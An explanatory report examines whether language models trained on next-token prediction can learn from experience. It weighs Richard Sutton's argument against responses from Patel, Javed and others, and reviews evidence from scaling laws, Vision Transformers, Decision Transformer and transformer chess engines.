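# Can a model built for next-token prediction learn from experience, or does that need a different architecture?

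## What separates a problem, an objective, an architecture and a learning procedure?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions fit that writing closely. Most developers then train it further, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer, before releasing it. After release the weights stay frozen, as the news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*. Praising an answer doesn't change them, and a chatbot that appears to remember last week's conversation is looking up notes in a separate database.

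People and animals also learn by acting, observing what follows and acting differently next time. Researchers disagree about whether a text predictor can come to do this. Some, including Richard Sutton, hold that no amount of scale will be enough, because predicting text and learning from experience are different problems. Others, such as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expect continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from the human ability. People often describe the dispute as one about "architecture", which is unhelpful because the word can then refer to the network's wiring, the task it was trained on, the freezing of its weights, or all three.

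### Four things to keep apart

Researchers who use neural networks as models of the brain already draw most of the distinctions needed here. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a review, lists the objective, the learning rule and the architecture as the three things a designer specifies, and *Beyond the reducing valve* adds the training data. This report also needs to distinguish the problem itself. In the introduction to their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto trace many confusions in their field to a failure to separate problems from the methods that solve them.

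The problem is the task someone sets for a system, defined by what the system observes, what it can change and what counts as success. The objective is the quantity that training minimises or maximises. The architecture is the form of the computation (layers, connections, memory), fixed before learning begins. The learning procedure is the rule and schedule for changing the weights, including whether they keep changing after release.

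*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) describes Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. Its architecture is an 80-layer transformer, a design explained below. Its objective is next-token prediction, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its learning procedure is an optimiser called AdamW, which uses prediction errors to make small changes to the weights. Training stops after 1.4 trillion tokens.

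Each of these can change while the others stay the same. Chinchilla was trained with the optimiser AdamW, and its predecessor, Gopher, with the older Adam. Hoffmann and colleagues changed only the learning procedure when they compared the two optimisers. AdamW pulled ahead only about 80% of the way through training but finished notably better. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) compared architectures in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* by training several designs, each with 3 billion weights, on the same 164 billion tokens. Recurrent networks, which carry a memory of fixed size from token to token, made poorer use of long texts than a standard transformer did. A developer could also change only the objective, by keeping Chinchilla's layers, optimiser and text but training it to restore corrupted passages.

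A model can be given a new problem without being retrained. Chinchilla's training objective rewarded probable continuations of text, whether or not they were true. Hoffmann et al. then gave it a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and it answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

### Predicting text

For a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, … the next-token loss is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

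where θ stands for the weights and p_θ for the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next, given all the tokens before it. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, the token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.25 it adds about 1.4. Training computes the direction in which each weight would have to move to lower the loss, moves all of them a small step that way, and repeats.

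Nearly all current language models compute p_θ with some version of the transformer, a stack of similar layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the computation at the current token use information from earlier tokens, and a small network then processes the result. The model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token it has processed, and it scans them each time it produces a new token. They are its working record of the conversation. This record grows with the text, so each new token takes more computation. The model normally discards the record when the conversation ends. The weights are the same for every user and every conversation.

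### Acting in an environment

Learning from experience starts from a loop in which an agent observes something, chooses an action, receives a new observation and a reward, and chooses again. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) describes this loop with four parts. A history h is the sequence of actions and observations so far. An agent is a function from histories to probabilities over actions. An environment is a function from a history and an action to probabilities over the next observation. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of action and observation, and the agent does well if some statistic of those numbers, such as their long-run average, is high.

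| | Next-token training on recorded text | The agent's loop |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the data | The people who wrote the text | The agent and its environment together |
| Do the learner's outputs alter later data? | No: the next recorded token is the same whatever the model predicted | Yes: an action can change every later observation |
| Goal | High probability on the recorded token | High reward over time |
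| Need to explore | None | The agent has to try actions whose results it does not know |
| When learning stops | When the training run ends | Once the agent has a good enough strategy, or never |

The contrast in the second row holds during training but is weaker in use. A deployed model that writes text reads its own earlier words as input, and one that can run programs also reads their output, so what it produces affects what it observes next. The formalism also covers prediction, since recorded text is an environment that the agent's actions don't affect. Abel and colleagues show that continual supervised learning, in which a model keeps learning from labelled examples that change over time, is a special case of their definition. The two problems are therefore related. But Sutton and Barto consider learning by interaction distinctive because the learner must find out by trial which actions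 lead to reward, often much later, and the special case leaves this out.

As for the last row, reinforcement learning does not always require an agent to keep learning forever. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent that masters Go and can then stop learning. They call a problem "continual" only if the best agents never stop learning.

### Learning in context, and learning without end

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that in her company "green" means a cancelled order, and the chatbot interprets her next ten messages accordingly. Its behaviour has changed without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. According to Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated this in 2020. A weight update that taught the same fact would outlast the conversation and could affect every other user.

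Whether in-context learning counts as learning depends on the definition. Transformer uses the word only for changes to weights. Abel and colleagues define learning by behaviour: an agent learns if it can be described as switching among a set of simpler strategies in response to its history. They also prove that infinitely many such sets exist for any agent. A frozen model never switches, and so never learns, if each strategy is one setting of the network's weights, but it may switch with every prompt if the strategies are ways of handling particular tasks. This definition alone therefore can't settle whether a frozen model learns, and the important questions are how much it can acquire in context and how long that lasts. Andrew Lampinen, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), regards the sharp line between learning in context and learning in weights as an artificial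 feature of present systems, with no equivalent in animals.

Continual learning means gaining knowledge and skill throughout use without losing what is still needed or the ability to learn more. Networks that keep training are prone to both losses, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity. Continual learning and learning from experience can each occur without the other. Tandon and colleagues built a model whose weights keep changing as it reads a long document, with next-token prediction as the objective throughout. It never acts on anything, so it learns continually but not from experience in the sense used here. A Go program that trains on its own games and then plays with frozen weights has learned from experience but does not learn continually.

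Practical schemes can fall between the two. A developer might collect a coding agent's successful sessions every month and train the next release on them. The blogger nathom, in *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, calls this a bandaid, because between releases the agent's understanding of its current situation exists only in its stored keys and values. That description seems right, but how well monthly updates would work is an empirical question.

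### What a scaling law measures

The belief that larger models will close the gap draws much of its force from scaling laws, fitted formulas for how error falls as parameters (another word for weights), data or compute grow. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the average loss per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, describe this as arguably still the most popular form.

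A/N^α is the extra loss of the best transformer of size N compared with an ideal predictor. B/D^β is the loss added by training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. E is the ideal predictor's loss, which is above zero because writers could usually have continued in more than one way, and no predictor can remove that uncertainty. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) gave an earlier formula with no such term, so its predicted loss tends to zero as models and training runs grow.

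Hoffmann's group estimated E, the loss floor, at 1.69. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and got 1.82, with α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and one of the original lead authors confirmed this. With the corrected constants, a model of Chinchilla's size and training has a predicted loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor, 0.08 comes from the model's limited size and 0.08 from its limited training. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by less than 0.02.

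Those figures are less certain than they look. Using four published sets of training runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for other constants that fit the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure, then extrapolated the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

E is a floor for one objective on one distribution of data. Code and novels have different floors, and even for a single body of text the floor depends on how many earlier tokens the predictor may use. A different objective needs its own fit. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applied the same formula to models that learn to restore corrupted text, and found that the exponents were similar but the best allocation used 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's rule prescribes. The formula also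 can't reveal a defect common to all transformers. If every transformer, however large, missed some pattern in text, the fitted value of E would include that shortfall.

L includes no actions or rewards, so a fall in L does not directly show whether a system can act and improve. It may still be indirect evidence, since Chinchilla beat Gopher both at predicting text and on the exam. But that link comes from testing the models on exam questions, and a link to learning from experience would need separate tests.

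### Five kinds of limit

When a system fails at something, at least five explanations are open.

- An expressivity limit: no setting of the weights makes the architecture compute the required function. A transformer stripped of its attention layers has access only to the latest token, so with fixed weights it cannot use the one before.
- A learnability limit: suitable weights exist, but the training used does not find them. The Rio Times, in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), reports an experiment at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%.
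- An objective limit: training succeeds, but at the wrong thing. A model that predicts the moves of weak chess players perfectly will reproduce their blunders.
- A data limit: the training data lack the information. No archive contains the result of an experiment that nobody has run.
- A compute limit: the method would work, but costs too much. Attention over a text as long as years of human experience is an example.

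The MIT edit repaired a known bug in the small model, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. The result therefore shows that better weights existed in this case, but gives little evidence of how often they exist.

The transformer without attention also shows that a limit of the learning procedure can easily be mistaken for a limit of the architecture. Tandon and colleagues used this model as a toy example and let its weights change as it read. After each token, the model took one training step on its own prediction error, which stored some information about the earlier tokens in the weights. This helped only slightly when the starting weights came from ordinary training, but when they had been trained specifically to work well after such updates, the model predicted almost as well as one with full attention. The layers were the same in every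 case, so the architecture was unable to use earlier tokens only while the weights stayed frozen.

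## What is the argument that scaling next-token prediction cannot yield learning from experience?

Richard Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for the results of its own actions, and won the 2024 Turing Award. He made the argument in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. The two men often talk past each other and Sutton never sets his case out as a list, but it amounts to roughly this:

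1. Text records what people said and did. It does not record what the world does in reply to the model's own outputs.
2. Predicting the next token is not a goal in the world, so while the model is in use nothing makes one output right and another wrong.
3. When something unexpected happens in use, the model does not change.
4. Learning from experience means acting towards a goal, observing the consequences and changing in response.
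5. More parameters, text and computing power make a model better at predicting text, and supply none of those things.

If all five hold, scale improves the wrong thing.

Step 1 is about the data and step 2 is about the objective. Step 3 is about the learning procedure, since a developer could let the same network keep updating its weights. Step 4 defines the problem. Step 5 is consistent with the scaling laws, whose loss includes no actions or rewards, but a better predictor might still be a better learner once someone supplies what is missing.

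None of the five is about architecture in the strict sense. The word comes mostly from Patel, who asks why learning from experience would need "a whole new architecture". Sutton answers with a point about how researchers behave, and doesn't mention layers or attention. His design for an agent has a policy, which chooses actions; a value function, which estimates how well things will go in the long run; a perception component, which summarises the current situation; and a transition model, which predicts what each action would lead to. But these are functions, and a transformer could in principle compute any of them.

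### World models, goals and ground truth

Sutton holds that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel objected that a chatbot can predict how a user will probably respond if you ask it to. Sutton replied that this isn't a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model won't change if the user does something else. But failing to learn from a mistake, which is step 3, doesn't show that a system had no model of the world. A weather simulation with fixed equations is a model of the world even if nobody corrects it when it predicts rain and the day stays dry.

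Step 1 is also weaker than it first appears, because a great deal of text records the results of people's actions, including laboratory reports, chess games, and long discussions of a software bug that end with the fix that worked. No archive can contain the result of the model's own action in the situation it faces now, which is a real gap but a narrower one than "text is only what people say" suggests.

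Patel suggested that next-token prediction is itself the model's goal. Sutton disagreed because he thinks a goal has to involve changing something, and the model's predictions don't change which tokens arrive. Earlier in the interview, he had cited the lack of a goal to argue against the popular idea that pretraining, the long first phase of training on recorded text, gives a model a good "prior", or initial set of beliefs, for later learning. He argued that a prior has to be a belief about something one can check. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can test people's advice against the rewards it gets, whereas a chatbot in conversation has no such test.

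This is correct about next-token prediction alone. But developers now train most models further, with rewards for things like correct answers to mathematics problems, and Patel asked why that doesn't count as a goal. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case. The rules of proof are known in advance, so finding a proof resembles planning, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned by observing them. So he seems to accept that a model trained this way has a goal, but to doubt how far the method extends.

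### Weights that never change

In 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they emphasized step 3 most. The host asked whether assistants that remember their users and learn in context are already continual learners. Sutton replied, "Their weights never change".

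Javed was a little more accommodating. He accepts that new context changes a model's state, but thinks the weights have to be able to change too. His example is people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where one's limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet, so the brain has revised something that had been true for decades. He also counts the code-completion model from Cursor, a maker of programming tools, as continual learning, because the company updates the weights from its users' data. But he complains that the update pools data from very many people, so one user can't teach her own copy something specific.

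Sutton and Javed use the big world hypothesis to argue that even a very large model can't learn everything beforehand, so its weights have to keep changing. The hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, not least because it contains other agents, and two equally large systems can't fully model each other. An agent must therefore rely on approximations, and the best approximation is one tuned to the part of the world it is currently in. In the interview with Patel, Sutton applied this to a new employee, who becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues whom nobody could have described in advance.

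*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalises the hypothesis mathematically. Earlier formal versions capped the agent's memory or computation, somewhat arbitrarily. This version puts the agent inside the environment, which is a system that can run any program. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell changes according to its eight neighbours. The agent is a program that runs on a finite patch of the grid, receiving inputs, updating its internal state and producing outputs. However large the patch is, the environment is larger, so scaling the agent up never removes the constraint. The agent's objective, called interactivity, is to behave in ways that grow more complex while remaining predictable from its own past. In this setting, any agent that stops learning is suboptimal.

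How much this proves depends on the objective. In their experiments, Lewandowski and colleagues measured interactivity as the reduction in prediction error that continued learning brings, compared with an agent that stops learning. An agent that stops learning scores zero by definition, but that doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary job, such as booking flights, must keep learning to do it well. They also suggest thinking of "internal state" as weights, but the keys and values that a transformer stores as it reads seem to fit the definition too. The formal result therefore supports continued adaptation of some kind, which is less than Sutton wants. The experiments also suggest that text prediction isn't the only obstacle. Ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity on a synthetic problem with no human text in it, whereas deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply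 and add, did better as they grew.

### Why not synthetic data?

Sutton rejects the idea that developers could make up for any shortage of human text by having models write more or by building simulated environments. He called it "a big mistake" when Sequoia Capital's host raised it.

Javed argues that someone has to decide which synthetic data are good, which makes human expertise the bottleneck. Suppose you want a drone to navigate by echolocation, as a bat does. An expert would first have to work out what the training data should look like, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need the expert. Sutton argues that the program generating the data is small compared with the world, so it will leave out things like the friction and wear in a robot's motors, or what the person across the table is thinking.

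The host pointed out that some self-driving companies train mostly in simulation and then adjust to real roads, apparently with success. Javed replied that engineers must have repeatedly corrected the simulator against reality, and that he'd like the agent to do this itself. He is happy for agents to practise in simulators that they have learned from their own experience. His point about who does the correcting seems reasonable, but it implies that practice in a simulator works when the simulator is good. The boundary is also blurry in programming. A model that writes code and trains on whatever passes the tests is generating its own data, and the tests do most of the filtering, although people still choose the tasks.

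### The Bitter Lesson, read both ways

Both sides appeal to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay written before the current language models existed. Sutton described how AI researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into systems, which helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and a breakthrough eventually came from an opposing approach that relied on search and learning and improved with more computing power. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, and speech recognition and computer vision had similar histories.

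People who favour scaling language models often cite the essay in support. Sutton now thinks its lesson counts both for and against these models. They replaced hand-built treatments of language with a simple method that could use enormous amounts of computation, which fits the lesson. But they also put human knowledge into a machine, and the internet is finite, so he expects systems that get their data from experience to overtake them. He repeated this prediction in a lecture at UCLA, *The future of AI* (2026).

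Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, restated this argument more sharply than Sutton had. Developers use most of a language model's computing power to run it after release, when it learns nothing. Even during training, it needs the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience. When developers add reinforcement learning, people supply the environments and choose the skills. The method therefore wastes most of its computation and depends on scarce human input, which is exactly what Sutton warned against in his essay.

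As evidence about the future, though, the lesson is a generalization from a handful of cases. In most of them, the losing methods relied on knowledge that researchers had written in by hand, as rules or features. A language model learns its knowledge by a general method from very large amounts of data, so it isn't obvious whether it resembles the methods that lost or the ones that won. Sutton would point to a line near the end of the essay, where he asks for agents that can discover as we do, not merely contain what we have discovered. When Patel asked why one couldn't start with a language model and add experience afterwards, Sutton agreed that nothing in principle forbids it, but said it has always turned out badly in practice. He suggested, while admitting he was speculating, that this is because people become locked into the human-knowledge approach. That prediction about research groups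 may be right, but it doesn't limit what a pretrained network can learn.

### Systems that can test their own output

Sutton narrowed the claim further in a 2026 talk, which The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports. He described discovery as producing different options, testing them and keeping what works. He said ordinary generative models produce plenty of new ideas but have no way to evaluate them. He called systems that do have a way "capable of true creativity and true discovery". His examples include AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program; AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a computer can check; and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

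Including Claude Code matters because it runs on a large language model pretrained on text. Code either runs or fails, which provides the standard of right and wrong that was missing in step 2. So a network that began as a text predictor can take part in discovery if something else evaluates its output. Step 3 still holds, because the process saves the working program in a file but leaves the model's weights unchanged. The Decoder notes that it is also unclear how far such loops extend beyond games, code and other tasks with clear tests.

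### Observation, action and a controller

One prominent version of the argument is partly about architecture. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) start from how children learn and propose a three-part design.

System A learns from observation. It takes data from some source, splits each item into an input and a target, and adjusts itself to predict the target. Next-token prediction is one example. Another is the infant who, between 6 and 12 months, gets better at hearing the sounds of her native language and worse at hearing those of others. System B learns from action, by choosing a policy π that maximises expected reward:

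J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ the action taken, r the reward, and γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Learning to walk is the standard example, since children don't start by copying how adults walk.

System A scales well and finds abstract patterns, but it can't choose its own data and has trouble telling causes from correlations. System B can find new solutions, but needs a great many trials and a well-specified reward. Each makes up for some of the other's defects. Observation gives an agent a compact description of its situation and a model with which to plan, so it has less to try blindly. Action lets it seek out informative data, including the results of interventions that separate cause from correlation. Dupoux and colleagues point out that the two already work together in narrow domains. MuZero, another DeepMind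 program, learned an internal simulation of Go and of video games and planned with it. (Sutton told Sequoia Capital that there were no instances of learning a model and then planning with it, which is hard to square with MuZero. Javed at once qualified this to models built on abstractions that the system has discovered for itself.)

The new part is System M, a controller. It monitors a few summary signals, such as prediction error and uncertainty, and opens or closes connections among System A, System B and a memory of past episodes. This controls when the model observes, acts or replays old experiences, and what it learns from. Human engineers currently do this job by fixing the sequence of training phases in advance.

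A controller and an episodic memory would be new components with new connections, so adding them would change the architecture even in the strict sense. But Dupoux and colleagues call the design a blueprint and have not built it. They also acknowledge the problem that each of the three parts relies on the others to get started. Their account of what a self-directed learner needs is plausible, but they give much less reason to think that a pretrained language model couldn't serve as System A. They also give learning from other people a larger role than Sutton does, treating imitation as a documented ability of children that combines both kinds of learning, while he regards it as a small addition to trial and error.

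### What it takes to predict text

Defenders of next-token prediction think that Sutton underrates how much a good predictor has to know. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that training on human writing does not limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it. For example, a web page might list products of two large prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. The page's writer only has to pick primes and multiply them, but predicting the factors from the product requires factoring it, which is far harder. Scientific papers are somewhat similar, because the researcher only had to write down what happened in the experiment, while a predictor has to anticipate it. Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with a shorter version of the argument, that learning to predict text is learning to predict the causal processes behind it.

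This is a good answer to the claim that a model of what people say can't also model the world. To predict what a chemist will report, it helps to model the chemicals as well as the chemist. But the argument is about what the training objective rewards, and a trained model may fall well short of that. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't predict the two prime factors of a number when the primes are large.

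Even perfect prediction would also be limited, because a perfect predictor reproduces the distribution of its data. After the words "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", the correct prediction is whatever tends to follow such words in existing writing, perhaps "still unknown". Even if the network had somehow worked out a cure, stating it would be a prediction error. Disguising the prompt as a medical textbook from 2060 doesn't help much, since such passages written today are mostly fiction. Accurate prediction produces true statements about arithmetic and geography, but it also reproduces the errors and gaps in what writers knew. Besides, a body of text is often consistent with many accounts of what produced it, and only an experiment would decide between them. The network may contain more knowledge than its predictions reveal, but extracting it requires some signal other than the loss on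 recorded text.

A different defence is based on the brain. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections to predict better. If the theory is right, predicting the next piece of a stream can produce a rich model of the world. Sutton does not dispute this. He lists prediction among the basic processes of animal learning, and his own design includes a transition model trained by prediction. But he thinks it matters that an animal's stream includes the results of its own movements and that its brain never stops adjusting its connections.

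### Pretraining as a starting point

Patel agrees with Sutton that learning from recorded text isn't enough, but denies that it is a dead end. He borrows Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were a necessary step between water wheels and solar panels. He also uses one of Sutton's favourite examples. AlphaGo began by learning from human games and still became superhuman, though AlphaZero became better without them. Sutton takes this to show that human data holds a system back, while Patel thinks it shows that the data does no lasting harm. The example supports both views, since Sutton is talking about which method wins in the end and Patel about whether a system that starts from human data can keep improving.

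Patel's reasoning is that a system that learns from reward has to succeed occasionally, or there is nothing to reinforce. A network with random weights will essentially never write a valid proof by chance, whereas a pretrained one might do so once in a hundred attempts, and training can build on that success. Patel points to models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning, and says that nobody could have trained them to that level from scratch. He therefore thinks that whether to call the prior a world model or a model of humans is mostly a question of words.

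He goes further and argues that imitation is just reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. This is nearly right. Suppose the model samples a token and receives a reward of 1 if it matches the recorded token x, and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is p_θ(x), the probability it gave to x, and

∇p_θ(x) = p_θ(x) ∇log p_θ(x)

where ∇ denotes the direction and rate of steepest increase as the weights change. Next-token training follows ∇log p_θ(x), so for any single token the two push the weights in the same direction. They differ in strength. The reward learner gains almost nothing from a token it considered very unlikely, which is where the predictor learns most. What the equivalence leaves out is the thing Sutton cares about: the recorded text is fixed, so no action in these tiny episodes has any consequences.

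Patel concedes that a reward at the end of a task conveys only a few bits of information, even if the task took tens of thousands of tokens, and that animals clearly learn far more than that from what they observe. He thinks fairly simple additions might close the gap, such as letting a model decide when to fine-tune itself on what it has seen, or extending in-context learning across much longer spans, but he says he doesn't know whether they will work. He also expects that if language models reach human-level intelligence first, the systems they build to replace themselves will look like Sutton's.

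By 2026 Sutton had also softened his position. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and Javed said developers could do as much pretraining as they like, provided the model goes on learning afterwards. But Javed doesn't think Oak Lab could take an existing model and start updating it. He would train a new foundation model from scratch, because the company's methods are meant to learn how to learn while they learn everything else. One of these methods, continual backpropagation, keeps adding new random units to a network. Patel thinks existing models may be good enough. He and Javed disagree about whether a network trained by ordinary next-token prediction can go on learning from the consequences of its own actions, or whether it has to be trained from the start to keep learning.

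## Have architectures built for one problem solved another, and at what cost?

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as an architecture for machine translation. The transformer beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than 2 points on BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations. It also did well at parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Other researchers then tried it on problems that have little to do with language.

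### Images

Until 2020 convolutional networks dominated image recognition. They slide the same small filters over the whole picture, so a filter that has learned to detect an edge in one corner detects it everywhere. Each filter also processes only neighbouring pixels. Both design choices build assumptions about pictures into the architecture.

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) left out nearly all of this. Their Vision Transformer cuts a picture into small squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, converts each square into a list of numbers, and processes the lists the way a standard transformer processes words. They pretrained models on three collections of labelled photographs, then fine-tuned each model and measured its accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories.

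| Photographs used in pretraining | Model with 86 million weights | Model with 307 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% |

When trained on 1.3 million photographs, convolutional networks were a few percentage points more accurate than transformers of comparable size, and the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one because it overfitted. With 303 million, the transformers did better than the convolutional networks. Because the three collections differ in more than size, Dosovitskiy's group also trained on random subsets of the largest. A small transformer did much worse than a convolutional network using similar computing power when both were trained on 9 million photographs, but better when they were trained on 90 million. The group's best transformer reached 88.6% accuracy, against 87.5% for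 a leading convolutional network that had used about four times as much computing power.

The transformer seems to have learned from the photographs some of what is built into a convolutional network. It learns a list of numbers for each square's position in the picture, and after training these lists were more alike for squares that were close together or in the same row or column. Giving the model explicit two-dimensional coordinates made no difference.

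Later work complicates the common claim that this result proves scale beats built-in assumptions. ConvNeXt, the redesigned convolutional network in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), matched or beat similarly sized image transformers after pretraining on a large dataset. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues pretrained convolutional networks on an even larger dataset and matched the reported accuracy of Vision Transformers with similar computing budgets. The transformer's lead in 2020 therefore probably owed something to which convolutional networks it was compared with. Enough data let the general architecture catch up with the specialised one, but didn't make specialisation a handicap.

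### Control as sequence prediction

Image recognition still has a fixed right answer for every input. Control, which means choosing actions over time to earn reward, is closer to what Sutton has in mind. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, turned it into a prediction problem. They took recordings of other agents at work and rewrote each as a sequence

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

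where s is the state, a the action, and R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T the total reward the agent went on to collect from time t to the end. A transformer of the GPT type learned to predict each recorded action from what came before it. To use the model, you enter the total reward you would like as R̂₁, let the model choose an action, subtract whatever reward arrives, and repeat. Nothing in training maximises reward. The model learns what agents did when things went well, and the user asks for a case in which things go well.

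The Decision Transformer worked better than one might expect. Chen and colleagues trained it on 500,000 recorded steps from each of four Atari video games, 1% of the experience of an earlier game-playing agent. They compared it with conservative Q-learning, a strong method that estimates the long-run value of each action from recordings. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, the Decision Transformer did better on Breakout (268 to 211) and slightly better on Seaquest, but slightly worse on Pong and far worse on Q*bert (15 to 104). On simulated walking robots, it averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for conservative Q-learning.

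It is less clear that the transformer is responsible for this success. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a plain two-layer network to imitate only the best 10% of the robot recordings. In tests where all the reward arrived at the end, this network beat the Decision Transformer on 7 of 9 datasets, with about half the weights and a third of the training time. The average scores, 78.2 and 75.4, are close enough that the difference may be noise, but even a tie would give no reason to prefer the more complex method in these tests.

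The Decision Transformer also has two known weaknesses. One is that, when asked for a high reward, it will imitate reckless actions that earned one by luck in the recordings. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) proves that this kind of training can recover the best strategy in a deterministic environment, but can fail badly in one with even a little randomness.

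The other weakness is an inability to stitch, which means to combine parts of different recordings. Suppose one recorded trip starts at home, turns left to a crossroads and earns nothing. A second starts at home, turns right and earns 1. A third starts somewhere else, passes the same crossroads and earns 10. The best plan from home is to turn left and then follow the third trip, but no recording from home shows a reward of 10. A method that estimates values can work this out, because it learns that the crossroads is worth 10 and therefore that turning left is too. According to the 2022 analysis, training of the Decision Transformer's kind can't do this in general, even with infinite data.

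Sutton's argument depends on a limit like this, one that no amount of scale removes. But this limit comes from the training objective, so a different network trained the same way would have it too. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) improved stitching by adding a quantity from reinforcement learning for the method to maximise. Omori and colleagues also mention a variant that keeps the transformer, adds estimates of long-run value, and consistently outperforms the original.

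### Chess without search

Chess programs have traditionally depended on search, trying many sequences of moves before choosing one. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer could play well without search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion training examples, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The transformer received a position and a move as text and learned to predict Stockfish's estimate. To play, it scored every legal move and picked the one with the highest score.

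The largest version, with 270 million weights, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Memorisation can't explain this, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. Model size and the amount of training data both mattered. The model with 9 million weights solved 88.9% of a set of chess puzzles and the largest solved 95.4%, but models with 7 million weights or more overfitted when trained on only 10,000 games.

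Against other programs the rating fell to 2299. Stockfish, with the same thinking time it had used to label the data, scored 2713 against programs, so the student was about 400 points behind its teacher. Some of the model's failures had little to do with its layers:

- It couldn't see when a position was about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw, because its input left out the history of the game.
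- It sometimes dithered in winning positions. The labels gave every forced checkmate the same 100%, so a win in three moves looked no better than a win in five. Ruoss and colleagues patched this by letting Stockfish choose when the model's top five moves all looked winning, so the ratings include a little outside help.
- It made occasional tactical mistakes, which other programs may punish more reliably than people do.

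Tactical mistakes are the weakness most likely to come from the architecture. A transformer of this kind performs the same number of steps on every position, whereas a search can look deeper in harder positions. Among models with the same number of weights, those with 16 layers solved far more puzzles than those with 2, but 32 layers did not improve the results further. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether more scale would close the gap to Stockfish or whether something new is needed, perhaps a different architecture.

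Later work improved the architecture but kept the transformer. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gave the network one token for each of the 64 squares and a component that adjusts attention to the geometry of the position, so that a rook's square can easily attend to squares a rook's move away. This added more than 100 rating points to Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source engine whose network normally works together with a search, while new versions of major engines rarely gain more than 50. The paper also describes models trained to predict people's moves. One with 79 million weights was right 57.1% of the time, compared with 55.9% for the previous best system, which had 355 million weights and used search.

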